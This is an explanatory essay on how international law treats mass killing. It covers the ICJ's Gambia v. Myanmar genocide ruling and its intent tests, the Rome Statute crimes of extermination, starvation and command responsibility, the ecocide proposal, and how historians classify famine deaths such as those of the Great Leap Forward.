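The Court let Gambia sue in 2022, although Gambia had suffered no injury of its own, because every party to the Convention has an interest in the others keeping it. The case concerned the Rohingya of northern Rakhine State, who numbered about 815,000 before Myanmar's 2017 operations there. On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security outposts, and Myanmar began what it called clearance operations the same day. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) summarises the findings that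 soldiers shot people indiscriminately, killed them with knives and burned them in their houses. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide with references to the judgment's paragraphs, gives a figure of about 392 partly or wholly destroyed villages.

The judges thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, but they did not settle on a total. The estimate came from a UN fact-finding mission, which needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings. The judges therefore used its reports with some caution, though they thought its methods were rigorous. They ignored its legal conclusions and drew their own.

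They found that Myanmar had committed three of the acts listed in Article II: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. Gambia did not prove a fourth, deliberately inflicting destructive living conditions.

The ordinary intent required for killing was fairly easy to satisfy. According to Aceris Law, it was enough that a soldier knew death was a likely consequence of his actions. Knowledge under the Model Penal Code would require practical certainty, so the Court's standard is close to recklessness. This lower standard matters when troops fire into a village without aiming at anyone. Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* points out that leaders who want to destroy a group may do it by steering soldiers into indiscriminate attacks, and that the soldiers may then feel only extreme indifference to whether anyone dies. To have specific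 intent, the leaders must still act with the purpose of destroying the group.

Ten thousand deaths are a little over 1 percent of 815,000 people, so the meaning of "destroy" was important, as was the size of the "part" of the group that Myanmar had targeted. The judges held that the Rohingya of northern Rakhine were a substantial part of the whole group by their numbers alone. They kept the physical or biological reading of destruction and excluded the destruction of a culture, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From a word coined in 1944 to ICJ's Rohingya ruling*. But they added that a group can be destroyed without killing or even physically injuring its members, because the Convention's list of acts includes serious mental harm and the removal of children. This partly accepts the wider reading that Deen-Racsmány had defended, but keeps it tied to the listed acts.

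Gambia had no written order to destroy the Rohingya, so the case turned on inference. The majority refused to look only for a rigid or uniform pattern in the military operations. In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they grouped the relevant factors under four headings:

- the general context, which covered discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement
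- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, which the authorities razed while resettling other communities in the area
- acts that "violate the foundations" of the group, namely sexual violence and attacks on children
- the systematic nature and scale of the conduct

Some of these are not genocidal acts themselves. A law that denies people citizenship does not kill them, but the Court used it as evidence of what the soldiers were trying to achieve when they killed.

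The military's use of Facebook is a good example. The judges found that the military had organised a coordinated network there, which portrayed the Rohingya as a threat and encouraged hostility towards them. They counted this as part of the context from which they inferred intent. But by 14 votes to one they rejected Gambia's separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The network therefore helped prove the state's own purpose without amounting to a breach of the Convention by itself. (What Facebook's ranking system contributed to the spread of such posts is a separate matter.)

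### Why counter-insurgency did not explain the killings

Myanmar's main defence was that its forces were fighting insurgents. The judges accepted that Rohingya militants had attacked security posts and that credible evidence tied them to violence against civilians. They also accepted that a state can have a military aim and a genocidal intent at the same time. The National's *Rohingya targeted for destruction* (2026) reported that Philippe Sands had argued this for Gambia at the January hearings.

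The second test requires an intent to destroy the group to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The evidence can pass this test even if the state also had a military aim, because the judges ask whether another explanation could account for the evidence on its own. A general may really want to defeat a rebellion, but that aim alone doesn't explain an order to kill infants.

The majority rejected counter-insurgency as an explanation because many features of the operations were "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency ...". Soldiers had directly targeted women and children, committed widespread sexual violence and attacked people who were already fleeing. The authorities later cleared village sites and settled other communities in the area, which also had little to do with catching militants.

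The majority rejected two further explanations, forced displacement and collective punishment. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports their view that the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what a wish to punish the population could explain. The other six judges disagreed with the majority on this point.

### Did the majority lower the threshold?

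In a joint dissent, the six had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain them. In Akin's summary, they accused the majority of lowering the threshold by adding up contextual material instead of ruling out the alternatives.

The majority did not change the wording of the tests. Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk! that it reaffirmed the "fully conclusive" standard despite an invitation from Judge Hilary Charlesworth to do otherwise, and that most of its discussion of evidence restates earlier rulings. The majority allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar had kept investigators out or withheld information. But the Court has used that formula since 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian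 waters. If the majority diluted the tests, it must have done so in how it applied them.

Adding up circumstantial evidence is normal, but the dissenters were right that it has a weakness. A fact helps a judge choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Hate speech, burned villages and decades of discriminatory laws are what one would expect from a government that wanted to destroy the Rohingya, but also from one that wanted to drive them all into Bangladesh. A court could collect a hundred such facts without ruling out expulsion as the aim. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, similarly object that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

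Other facts do separate the explanations. An army that only wants people to leave has little reason to shoot them on the road out or to kill small children. Punishment might explain that cruelty, but it doesn't explain why the authorities settled other people on the land afterwards. A combination of the two is harder for the majority to answer. If the army meant to drive the Rohingya out and to terrorise and punish them on the way, that would account for much of the evidence and for why most of the Rohingya reached Bangladesh alive. Their survival doesn't rule out genocidal intent, though, since the Bosnian Serb army bused the women and small children out of Srebrenica and the Court still found genocide there.

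The finding therefore depends much more on the attacks on children and fleeing people, and on the scale of the killing, than on the laws and the Facebook posts. Whether a reader should side with the majority depends on whether they think this violence went well beyond what expulsion and punishment required. The context can confirm that judgment but should not replace it. The majority did widen the range of material that a future applicant can use, but the charge that they changed the threshold goes too far. Yuval Shany seems about right in *'Completely incoherent'*, where he told Weiss (2026) that "formally the bar remains the same" but that genocide has become easier to prove.

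Six judges considered expulsion a reasonable explanation, so it seems odd to say that only one inference is reasonable. Myanmar's government called the ruling "unfair" because it was not unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). But if disagreement among judges were enough to show that another explanation was reasonable, a single dissenter could block any finding of genocide. A court that decides by majority therefore has to let nine judges find their colleagues' explanation unreasonable.

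### South Africa v. Israel

Other governments watched the threshold closely. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that US officials tried to pressure the Court and its judges over it before the ruling. One reason is the case South Africa brought on 29 December 2023, which alleges that Israel has violated the Genocide Convention in Gaza. Israel denies this. It said in its March 2026 filing that its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups after the attack of 7 October 2023, according to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*.

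The Court has ordered provisional measures in that case but has not ruled on whether Israel breached the Convention. South Africa's written reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's answer to it on 22 May 2029, so a judgment is years away. The Myanmar ruling binds only Gambia and Myanmar, but its reasoning can still persuade judges elsewhere, as Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* explains. South Africa and Israel will presumably argue over the ruling's treatment of military aims.

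Most victims in Myanmar were already in the military's power when soldiers killed them, but Milanovic points out that most deaths in Gaza have come from the fighting itself. It therefore matters more in Gaza whether a killing can count under the Convention if the laws of war permitted it. The Court has now said that it can, but whether an army obeyed those laws may still be evidence of what it intended.

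### A duty that starts with a risk

The same treaty also requires states to prevent genocide, and a state can breach this duty without intending genocide. The duty begins once the state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk that someone will commit genocide. A government that never noticed the danger can therefore be in breach. What a state must do depends on its power to influence the people involved. It need not succeed, but it must make a reasonable effort and may not wait until the killing is over.

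Serbia lost part of the 2007 case because it did nothing to stop the Bosnian Serb leaders at Srebrenica, even though it had more influence over them than any other government and had information that should have alarmed it. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia wanted the massacre or even knew that one was certain. However, the judges awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have failed if Serbia had tried to prevent it.

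In Myanmar's case, the Court found a breach of this duty because the authorities had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks alongside the security forces. The claims it upheld under the Convention required very different things of the state's mind:

| Duty | What the state must have intended or known | Vote for a breach by Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Not to commit genocide | Intent to destroy the group | 9–6 |
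| To prevent genocide | It knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk | 9–6 |
| To investigate and punish | Reasonable grounds existed to suspect a prohibited act | 11–4 |
| To enact the necessary laws | Nothing | 14–1 |

The duty to prevent genocide comes closest to covering a state that meant no harm, but it still depends on somebody's intent. The Court held in 2007 that a state breaches this duty only if a genocide takes place. If nobody is trying to destroy a minority, a government that carelessly allows it to starve has not breached the duty, however many people die.

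## Which international crimes cover mass death without an intent to destroy?

A ruler who causes mass death without wanting to destroy a group can still be guilty of extermination, murder or a war crime. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, defines these crimes, and most of them require that the ruler knew people would die. A few provisions require less, but only in narrow circumstances. The treaty contains no general crime of causing mass death recklessly.

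### The default rule in Article 30

Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person intends a result if they want it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This default rule applies to every crime unless another provision sets a different mental element (International Criminal Court, 2021).

By this standard, the dam operator who opens the gates to save his turbines intends the villagers' deaths, because he is certain that the water will reach them. The operator who keeps the reservoir full after an engineer's warning probably does not intend any deaths. He hopes the wall will hold and knows only that it may give way, whereas the treaty requires awareness that the deaths will occur.

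The Court briefly accepted dolus eventualis, the weaker form of intent in the Brumadinho prosecution, in its first case, against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) recounts that the pre-trial judges ruled in January 2007 that Article 30 includes it. In September 2008, the same chamber avoided relying on the idea in the case of two other Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. Other pre-trial judges rejected it in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo, and in 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case held that the result must be virtually certain. Recklessness is therefore not enough at the Court unless a particular provision lowers the standard.

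Judges have little room to lower the required mental element. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires them to read definitions strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. They can, however, infer knowledge from the circumstances. A minister who received weekly reports of deaths, for example, would find it hard to deny knowing about them.

### Crimes against humanity

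Article 7 of the Rome Statute lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, extermination, enslavement and torture. They become crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of "a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and knows of the attack. The perpetrator need not intend to destroy a group, and for most of the acts the victims can belong to any group. The Cambodian tribunal could therefore convict Khmer Rouge leaders of crimes against humanity for killing members of the Khmer majority.

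The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which the member states adopted in 2002 to guide the judges, explains an "attack" as a course of conduct involving many of the listed acts. An attack need not involve soldiers or weapons. Orders to turn back food trucks could be enough if they are a way of killing civilians.

Each perpetrator must know that his conduct is part of the attack, or intend it to be, but he does not need to know the details of the plan. A soldier at a checkpoint who knows that his government is starving the region behind him knows enough, even if he has never seen the order.

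The policy requirement excludes far more unintended mass harm. A state or organisation must "actively promote or encourage" the attack on civilians. Under a footnote in the Elements, a government can, in exceptional circumstances, carry out such a policy by deliberately failing to act, but only if the failure is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack. Judges cannot infer a policy solely from the absence of action, so a government that does nothing while a region starves after a bad harvest is unlikely to meet the requirement.

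A mining company whose neglected dam collapses has no policy of attacking the people below it. Even an operator who floods the village to kill its people is guilty only of ordinary murder if he acts alone.

### Extermination by deprivation

Extermination comes closest to a crime of mass killing without genocidal intent. Under Article 7, it includes intentionally inflicting conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", for example by depriving people of food and medicine. The *Elements of Crimes* add that a perpetrator can kill directly or indirectly, and that "killed" means the same as "caused death". The perpetrator must cause at least one death as part of a mass killing, but the text sets no minimum number of deaths for a mass killing.

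The definition of extermination is worded much like paragraph (c) of the genocide definition, but it covers any part of a population. A government that starves a city because it votes for the opposition can be guilty of extermination, but it does not commit genocide against the voters, because the genocide definition does not protect political groups. If the government chooses its victims by religion or ethnicity and intends to destroy their group, the same deaths can be both crimes.

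International judges have disagreed about the mental element of extermination. An early judgment of the Rwanda tribunal suggested that recklessness or even gross negligence was enough. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this and required actual intent, according to Case Matrix Network, an online reference service for lawyers who work on international crimes. Its commentary concludes that Article 30 excludes recklessness and gross negligence at the International Criminal Court, but that it could be enough that the perpetrator was aware death would follow in the ordinary course of events.

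The word "calculated" leaves some doubt about whether knowledge is enough. If it means "designed", a minister who cuts off food to save money, knowing that people will die, has not inflicted the conditions that the definition describes. But the definition only "includes" starvation of this kind, so it does not rule out other ways of exterminating people, and the basic element is causing death, to which Article 30 applies. Knowledge therefore seems to be enough. A defence lawyer would answer that the definition is ambiguous and that Article 22 gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

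### Excessive attacks and starvation in war

Most war crimes that involve killing require the attacker to target civilians or other protected people. The crime of clearly excessive attack covers deaths that are only a side effect. Suppose a commander bombs a fuel depot knowing that the fire will kill 400 people in the flats next door, though he would prefer them to live. He commits this crime only if their deaths are "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage he expects.

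He must also have known that they would be excessive. The Elements, which Britain reprinted for its own courts in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2004* (2004), do not normally require a perpetrator to make such a value judgment. A torturer, for example, doesn't have to think of the pain he inflicts as "severe". But for an excessive attack, the Elements expressly require knowledge of the excess, so a commander who greatly overestimated the depot's importance has a defence. The crime also applies only in wars between states, since the Rome Statute's list of war crimes for civil wars has no equivalent.

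The Statute makes "intentionally using starvation of civilians as a method of warfare" a separate war crime. This means depriving civilians of things they need to survive, including by wilfully blocking relief supplies. A general who withholds food with the required intent commits the crime even if nobody dies, although deaths would make it graver.

At first this crime also applied only in wars between states, for reasons that Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute's Flawed Amendment Regime* (2019) calls largely accidental. In December 2019 the member states unanimously adopted a Swiss proposal to extend it to civil wars, where starvation most often occurs, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historic vote today* (2019). The amendment binds only the states that accept it, and takes effect for each a year after it accepts. It took effect for Latvia in February 2026, according to the country's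 legislation database, Likumi.lv.

Under the elements states adopted with the amendment, the perpetrator must have "intended to starve civilians as a method of warfare". The Case Matrix Network cites the commentator Michael Cottier's view that starvation must have been the perpetrator's purpose. Cottier would not call it a crime if an army, in an otherwise lawful operation, flooded farmland to stop enemy tanks and the lost harvest left civilians hungry.

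A prosecutor could reply that under Article 30 a person intends a result if he knows it will follow, and that the Elements do not define "intended" differently here. But the phrase "method of warfare" supports Cottier. A method is a means to an end, and the general who floods the fields gains nothing from the hunger.

### What a commander should have known

Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes by the people under their control, and for military commanders it lowers the mental element to negligence. A commander is guilty if he "should have known", given the circumstances at the time, that his forces were committing crimes or were about to, and he failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution. A general who never reads the reports that his soldiers are starving a town may therefore be guilty even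 though he didn't know.

A civilian superior, such as a minister, must either have known about the crimes or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, a standard close to recklessness. A general can be liable for carelessness that would not make a minister liable, perhaps because armies have a chain of command through which generals are supposed to learn what their soldiers are doing.

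In both cases, a subordinate must have committed a crime. The provision makes the superior liable when his failure to control subordinates led to that crime, but it does not create a crime of negligent mass killing. If the soldiers at the checkpoints believed that food was reaching the town by another road, they may have lacked the intent required for any crime. If so, the general is not liable under this provision, even if the whole town starves.

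### Ecocide

Environmental campaigners have made the most serious attempt to add a crime of mass harm with a lower mental element. In 2021 a panel of legal experts convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment.

"Substantial likelihood" replaces the near-certainty required by Article 30. A mining executive who has heard from his engineers that a dam full of toxic waste will probably fail knows of a substantial likelihood, even if he hopes it will hold. The proposed crime still requires knowledge, so an executive who never learned of the danger would not be guilty, however careless he was. An executive who accepted a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster to save a little money would probably not be guilty either, although a court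 applying the Model Penal Code might well find him reckless.

"Wanton" covers acts that break no other law. The panel explained it as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. This resembles the test for an excessive attack in war, which weighs harm against military advantage. An executive who breaks a pollution law cannot defend the act by pointing to its benefits, because it is already "unlawful".

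The comparison is the weakest part of the definition. A criminal court would have to decide how much destruction a mine or a power station is worth, which governments usually decide through planning law and politics. The comparison also gives a company that does great damage a reason to exaggerate the benefits. But without a test like this, the crime might cover lawful projects, such as a hydroelectric dam that floods a valley but supplies a country with electricity.

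Ecocide would cover mass death only where it comes with damage to the environment. The panel counted grave effects on human life as part of severe damage, so a flood of toxic waste that killed thousands could qualify, but a government stopping food trucks would not. The definition doesn't require the damage to happen, so the executive could be guilty while the dam was still standing, much like someone who risks a catastrophe under the Model Penal Code.

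Vanuatu called for such a crime in 2019. On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the panel's definition, according to *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), written for the association of lawyers who practise at the Court. The Democratic Republic of Congo later backed the proposal. *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that it was still pending in November 2026.

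The amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the member states. Even if adopted, it would bind only the states that accepted it. The Court could not prosecute a crime covered by the amendment if it was committed by nationals of a member state that refused it, or on that state's territory. China, India and the United States, the three largest emitters of greenhouse gases, are not members.

Soon after the proposal, Just Security called amending the Statute "a Herculean task" and told readers not to expect a prosecution soon. Jojo Mehta, head of Stop Ecocide International, replied to similar doubts in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* that the campaign had moved "at rocket speed", since hardly anyone had heard the word a few years earlier. That speed doesn't make the vote much easier to win, particularly now that the Court is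 struggling to defend itself. The United States imposed sanctions on the whole institution in October 2026. By the members' annual meeting that December, seven countries had announced over the previous year that they would leave, according to an Associated Press count in Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026).

The campaign has done better in national law. Stop Ecocide International counts twelve countries with a crime of ecocide or an equivalent, including Belgium, France and Ukraine, and Mauritius joined them in April 2026. European Union members had until May 2026 to put into national law a directive covering conduct "comparable to ecocide". Meanwhile, the Court's prosecutors published a policy paper in December 2025 on how they can charge environmental destruction under the four existing crimes, for example when someone pollutes a water supply as part of an attack on civilians. This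 approach keeps the existing mental elements, so it doesn't help prosecute an executive who only took a risk.

### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

Genocide has had its own treaty since 1948, but crimes against humanity have none outside the statutes of particular courts. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate one. According to FIDH's *Advancing towards a Convention on the prevention and punishment of crimes* (2026), the negotiators are working from draft articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2019.

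The draft treaty takes its definition of crimes against humanity almost word for word from Article 7, so it would not lower the mental element. It would require states to prevent and punish these crimes, and it would allow one state to sue another at the International Court of Justice unless the accused state had opted out. At present, a state that wants to bring a mass killing before the court usually has to call it genocide. If Gambia could have sued Myanmar for extermination or deportation, Gambia would not have needed to rule out expulsion as the aim.

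The preparatory committee for the UN conference on crimes against humanity held its first session in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026. The chairman postponed forming the group of officers who run the committee after Russia and some other countries objected, according to Xinhua's *Preparatory Committee For UN Conference On Crimes Against Humanity Opens 1st Session*. A United Nations list (2026) shows that the officers were in place by 27 January. China's envoy complained that governments had repeatedly manipulated the subject for political ends, according to Viet Nam News' *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law* (2026).

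Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose changes to the draft. *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (Pezzano, 2026) discusses the proposals about states' duty to act together to prevent these crimes. The committee will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027.

### One blockade under each crime

Suppose a government is fighting rebels in one of its regions. A minister orders the army to close the roads and turn back every food truck, and over the next year 100,000 civilians die of hunger. The death toll makes it easy to show that the harm was widespread and amounted to mass killing, but it does not prove what the minister intended.

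If the minister wanted the hunger to force the rebels to surrender, his conduct fits both the war crime of starvation and extermination well. He might instead say that he closed the roads to keep out weapons and thought people had enough food stored. That may be a good defence at first, but it weakens as reports of deaths come in. If he keeps turning back food after the first 10,000 deaths, he can hardly deny knowing that more people will die. The later deaths may then be extermination even if the early ones were not.

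He could still argue that his policy targeted the rebels, not civilians. That argument would be stronger if he had inspected the trucks for weapons and let the food through.

The table shows what a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have to prove, assuming that the Court has jurisdiction.

| Crime | Facts the prosecutor needs | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | The victims belong to a protected group | Purpose of destroying the group, at least in part |
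| Extermination | The blockade is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, under a state policy | Knowledge of the attack, and at least knowledge that people will die (purpose, if "calculated" means designed) |
| Starvation as a war crime | The 2019 amendment applies, because this is a civil war | Intent to starve civilians as a method of warfare, which Cottier reads as purpose |
| Clearly excessive attack | A war between states, so the charge is not available here | Knowledge that the civilian deaths would be clearly excessive |
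| Command responsibility of a general | His soldiers committed one of the available crimes, and he failed to act | Negligence: he should have known of their crimes |
| Command responsibility of a minister | Officials under his control committed one of the available crimes, and he failed to act | Knowledge of their crimes, or conscious disregard of clear information about them |
| Ecocide, if states adopt it | Acts likely to cause severe environmental damage, such as poisoning the region's farmland | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood of that damage |

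## How are mass deaths from famine and failed policy classified?

A famine caused by a blockade is easy to classify, because one order stops the food. Most of the deadliest famines of the twentieth century are harder to classify, because they came from farm policies, grain quotas and wartime controls that officials adopted for other reasons and then kept in place while people died. Few of those officials stood trial, so historians and political scientists have done most of the classifying. They largely agree that governments caused these deaths or could have prevented many of them, but they disagree about what the rulers wanted or knew, and about which states of mind make a famine count as killing.

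### Counting the dead

Hunger weakens people, who then die of typhus, dysentery or measles, and local officials often have reasons not to record starvation. Demographers therefore estimate excess deaths by subtracting the death rate expected without the crisis from the rate during it, then multiplying the difference by the population. Excess deaths are the usual index of a famine's severity, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025).

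China's official statistics give a death rate of 10.8 per 1,000 people in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960, the worst year of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. In a population of about 667 million, the difference of 14.6 per 1,000 comes to 9.7 million excess deaths in 1960. The same calculation for 1958, 1959 and 1961 adds 5.5 million, for a total of about 15 million.

Both the baseline death rate and the crisis rate are uncertain. The demographer Judith Banister thought that local registers had missed a large share of deaths, in normal years as well as bad ones. She put the 1960 death rate at about 45 per 1,000 and total excess deaths at 30 million. A higher baseline lowers the estimate and a higher crisis rate raises it, so careful researchers using the same registers can reach estimates that differ by a factor of two. Some popular figures presented as excess deaths also measure the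 fall in population instead, which includes babies never conceived because of hunger.

This calculation does not depend on anyone's state of mind. If militiamen beat a farmer to death for hiding grain and his daughter dies of dysentery the same week, the estimate rises by two. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that at least 45 million people died during the Chinese famine, at least 2.5 million of them by beating, torture or summary killing. He needed police files and party reports to count those 2.5 million separately, because death rates could not be used to distinguish them from the other deaths.

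Researchers can also estimate deaths without deciding what to call the event. The World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Starvation in Gaza?* sets aside the argument over the word "famine" and focuses on deaths from starvation and related causes.

### Democide and mass killing

The political scientist R. J. Rummel called any murder by a government "democide", whoever the victims were. The term has no minimum death toll, so a single political execution counts. *Death by Government* (Rummel 1994) gives a total of 169,198,000 murdered. Rummel later wrote that democide includes genocide, massacres, assassinations and "intentional famines". A famine that a government caused by mistake does not count, however many people it killed.

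In *Final Solutions*, Benjamin Valentino defines mass killing as the intentional killing of a massive number of noncombatants, meaning at least 50,000 deaths within five years. The victims need not belong to any particular kind of group. Stanton, in a review also titled *Final Solutions*, finds that only three of the book's eight case studies meet the legal definition of genocide.

Valentino counts deaths from hunger and disease as "intentional" when leaders confiscated or blocked food and could have expected many people to die. This standard is closer to knowledge or recklessness than to purpose. He does not count every famine death under Stalin and Mao as intentional, but he argues that their governments directed the worst of the hunger at people they regarded as enemies.

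Definitions like these now shape prevention. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of future atrocities, looks for "deliberate and sustained attacks on noncombatant civilians" who belong to a communal or political group. It also excludes killings by foreign armies, and its *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* gives a reasonable practical explanation: forecasters need a specific event to forecast and have limited staff. Under this definition, a country whose farm policy is about to starve a million people would not count as at risk, because nobody is attacking them. Famine forecasters, who track rainfall, food prices and fighting, would see the danger without having to determine the government's intent.

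### Killing and neglect

Stephen Wheatcroft, an economic historian of the Soviet Union, objected to counting every death under a regime in a single total. In *The Scale and Nature of German and Soviet Repression and Mass Killings*, Wheatcroft (1996) distinguishes purposive killing from death through criminal neglect or irresponsibility, comparing them to murder and manslaughter. He estimates that Hitler purposely killed at least five million innocent people and Stalin about one million, mostly by execution. If the count includes deaths from neglect and ruthlessness, Stalin probably caused more deaths than Hitler.

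His figures for Stalin are far below those of earlier historians, partly because he had access to archives that they lacked. Robert Conquest estimated that three million prisoners died in the Kolyma camps in the Soviet Far East. He worked from the number of prison ships, their capacity and the trips they could make in a year, and applied high annual death rates. Russian historians with access to the local archives found between 175,000 and 250,000 deaths. The disagreement was about evidence, and the archives largely settled it.

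Archival evidence could not settle how to classify some of the other cases. When guards control all the food, withholding it for long enough is hard to distinguish from killing. About 3 million of the 5.3 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died in captivity, many of them from hunger and cold. Wheatcroft's tables count these as deaths in detention rather than deliberate killings, but he admits that this is "rather arbitrary", since the Germans did very little to keep the prisoners alive. Later in the same article, he says that these deaths were arguably purposive.

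### Marcus's four degrees

In *Famine Crimes in International Law*, David Marcus (2003) turned this kind of distinction into a proposal for international law. He called a policy "faminogenic" if it creates or helps create a famine, and he graded governments by how deliberate their conduct is.

| Degree | What the government does | Crime under his proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Uses hunger to exterminate a troublesome population | Yes |
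| Second | Causes a famine through its policies, learns of the starvation and recklessly continues | Yes |
| Third | Ignores a famine although it arguably has the means to respond | No |
| Fourth | Cannot respond to a drought or price shock because it is incompetent or corrupt | No |

He stops after the second degree because he thinks indifferent and incompetent officials often lack the state of mind that international criminal law requires. He also declines to base the crime on the right to food, since states have accepted only a duty to realise that right gradually, as their resources allow.

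The table simplifies his first degree. He describes the offender as determined to exterminate a population, but his formal definition requires only that a person "knowingly creates, inflicts, or prolongs" the conditions for starvation. The definition therefore covers an official who exports grain to pay for machinery, certain that villagers will starve, even though he doesn't match the description.

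The line between the second and third degrees is the harder one to defend. Suppose two rulers receive the same report of mass starvation and ignore it because neither cares about the deaths. One caused the famine by seizing grain, while the other inherited a drought and had full granaries. Under the proposal, only the first is a criminal, because he caused the famine, even though both had the same state of mind. Marcus presents the degrees as steps in culpability, but this step depends at least as much on the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

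He also had to find a legal basis for punishing recklessness, since none of the international crimes he examined allowed it for a person's own acts. He used the responsibility of superiors for their subordinates. For example, a minister might set a grain quota that is lawful on its face. If the officials who collect the grain can see that the villagers will starve, they commit a first-degree crime, and the minister becomes responsible for it if he disregards their reports. If the officials honestly believe that the villagers have hidden stores, neither they nor the minister are liable.

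According to the World Peace Foundation, political scientists took up the degrees more readily than lawyers did. The legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum still sees a case for a crime specific to famine, but in *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation* he also questions whether criminal trials are a useful response to famine atrocities. The chapter *Genocide, Starvation and Famine* points to the word "famine" itself as a further obstacle, because it makes a catastrophe sound natural or accidental.

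### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong announced that China would leap into full communism and overtake Britain in steel. Officials merged farms into communes and moved peasants to furnaces and dams. Local leaders who feared punishment reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on those reports.

Estimates of the deaths run from about 15 million, based on official death rates, to Dikötter's 45 million. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* gives 30 million and calls the disaster largely preventable. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017) adopts the journalist Yang Jisheng's figure of about 36 million. A small minority doubts the whole range. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?* argues that the evidence for a massive toll is inconsistent and comes from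 unreliable sources, but even the toll implied by the government's own death rates makes that position hard to hold.

Mao could learn of the hunger from his own party, whose offices compiled detailed reports on it at the time. Econlib quotes Dikötter on the hundreds of party archives he used. Reports of shortages reached Beijing in the winter of 1958–59. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party conference at Lushan. Mao purged him, and ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes frightened officials returning to their provinces to "double down on Mao's policies". China exported more than four million tonnes of grain that year. The death rate peaked in 1960, and the leadership began a serious retreat only late that year, after investigators had described mass death in the Xinyang district of Henan. It started importing grain in 1961.

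Writers who think Mao wanted the deaths, or was content with them, rely heavily on two of his remarks. A Hudson Institute book review quotes him as saying that half of China "may well have to die" and adds that he was prepared for it. In that speech, from November 1958, he was warning officials not to take on too many construction projects at once. Schmalzer (2019) opens her chapter in *China's Great Leap Famine* with the other remark, from March 1959: "To distribute resources evenly will only ruin the Great Leap Forward." Dikötter thinks the passage that follows this remark, about letting half the people die so that the rest can eat, refers to peasants, but his critics say Mao meant industrial projects. On the critics' reading, neither remark shows that he wanted anyone to starve.

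The dates are better evidence of Mao's state of mind than the quotations. In early 1958 he may have been only negligent, since he believed his own harvest figures. At Lushan a senior colleague warned him, and he punished the colleague for it. From then on he was at least reckless, which matches Marcus's second degree almost exactly. By mid-1960 it is hard to see how he could have doubted that people were dying, so a single label for the whole famine hides how his culpability changed.

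Rummel's two totals show how much a death toll can depend on whether famine deaths are classified as murder. His first total for the People's Republic, 35,236,000 people murdered between 1949 and 1987, excluded the famine. In a message reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2005), he explained that he had thought fearful officials misled Mao about the harvest and that Mao changed course once he learned the truth. He had therefore considered the famine Mao's fault, but not murder.

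Then Rummel read Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao. It convinced him that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning and had not cared, so he concluded that the famine was intentional. He also replaced his own estimate of 27 million famine deaths with the book's 38 million. His new total, given in the headline of a message reposted in *Professor Rummel on Mao's millions and millions of murders* (2005), was 73 million, or about 77 million with killings before 1949.

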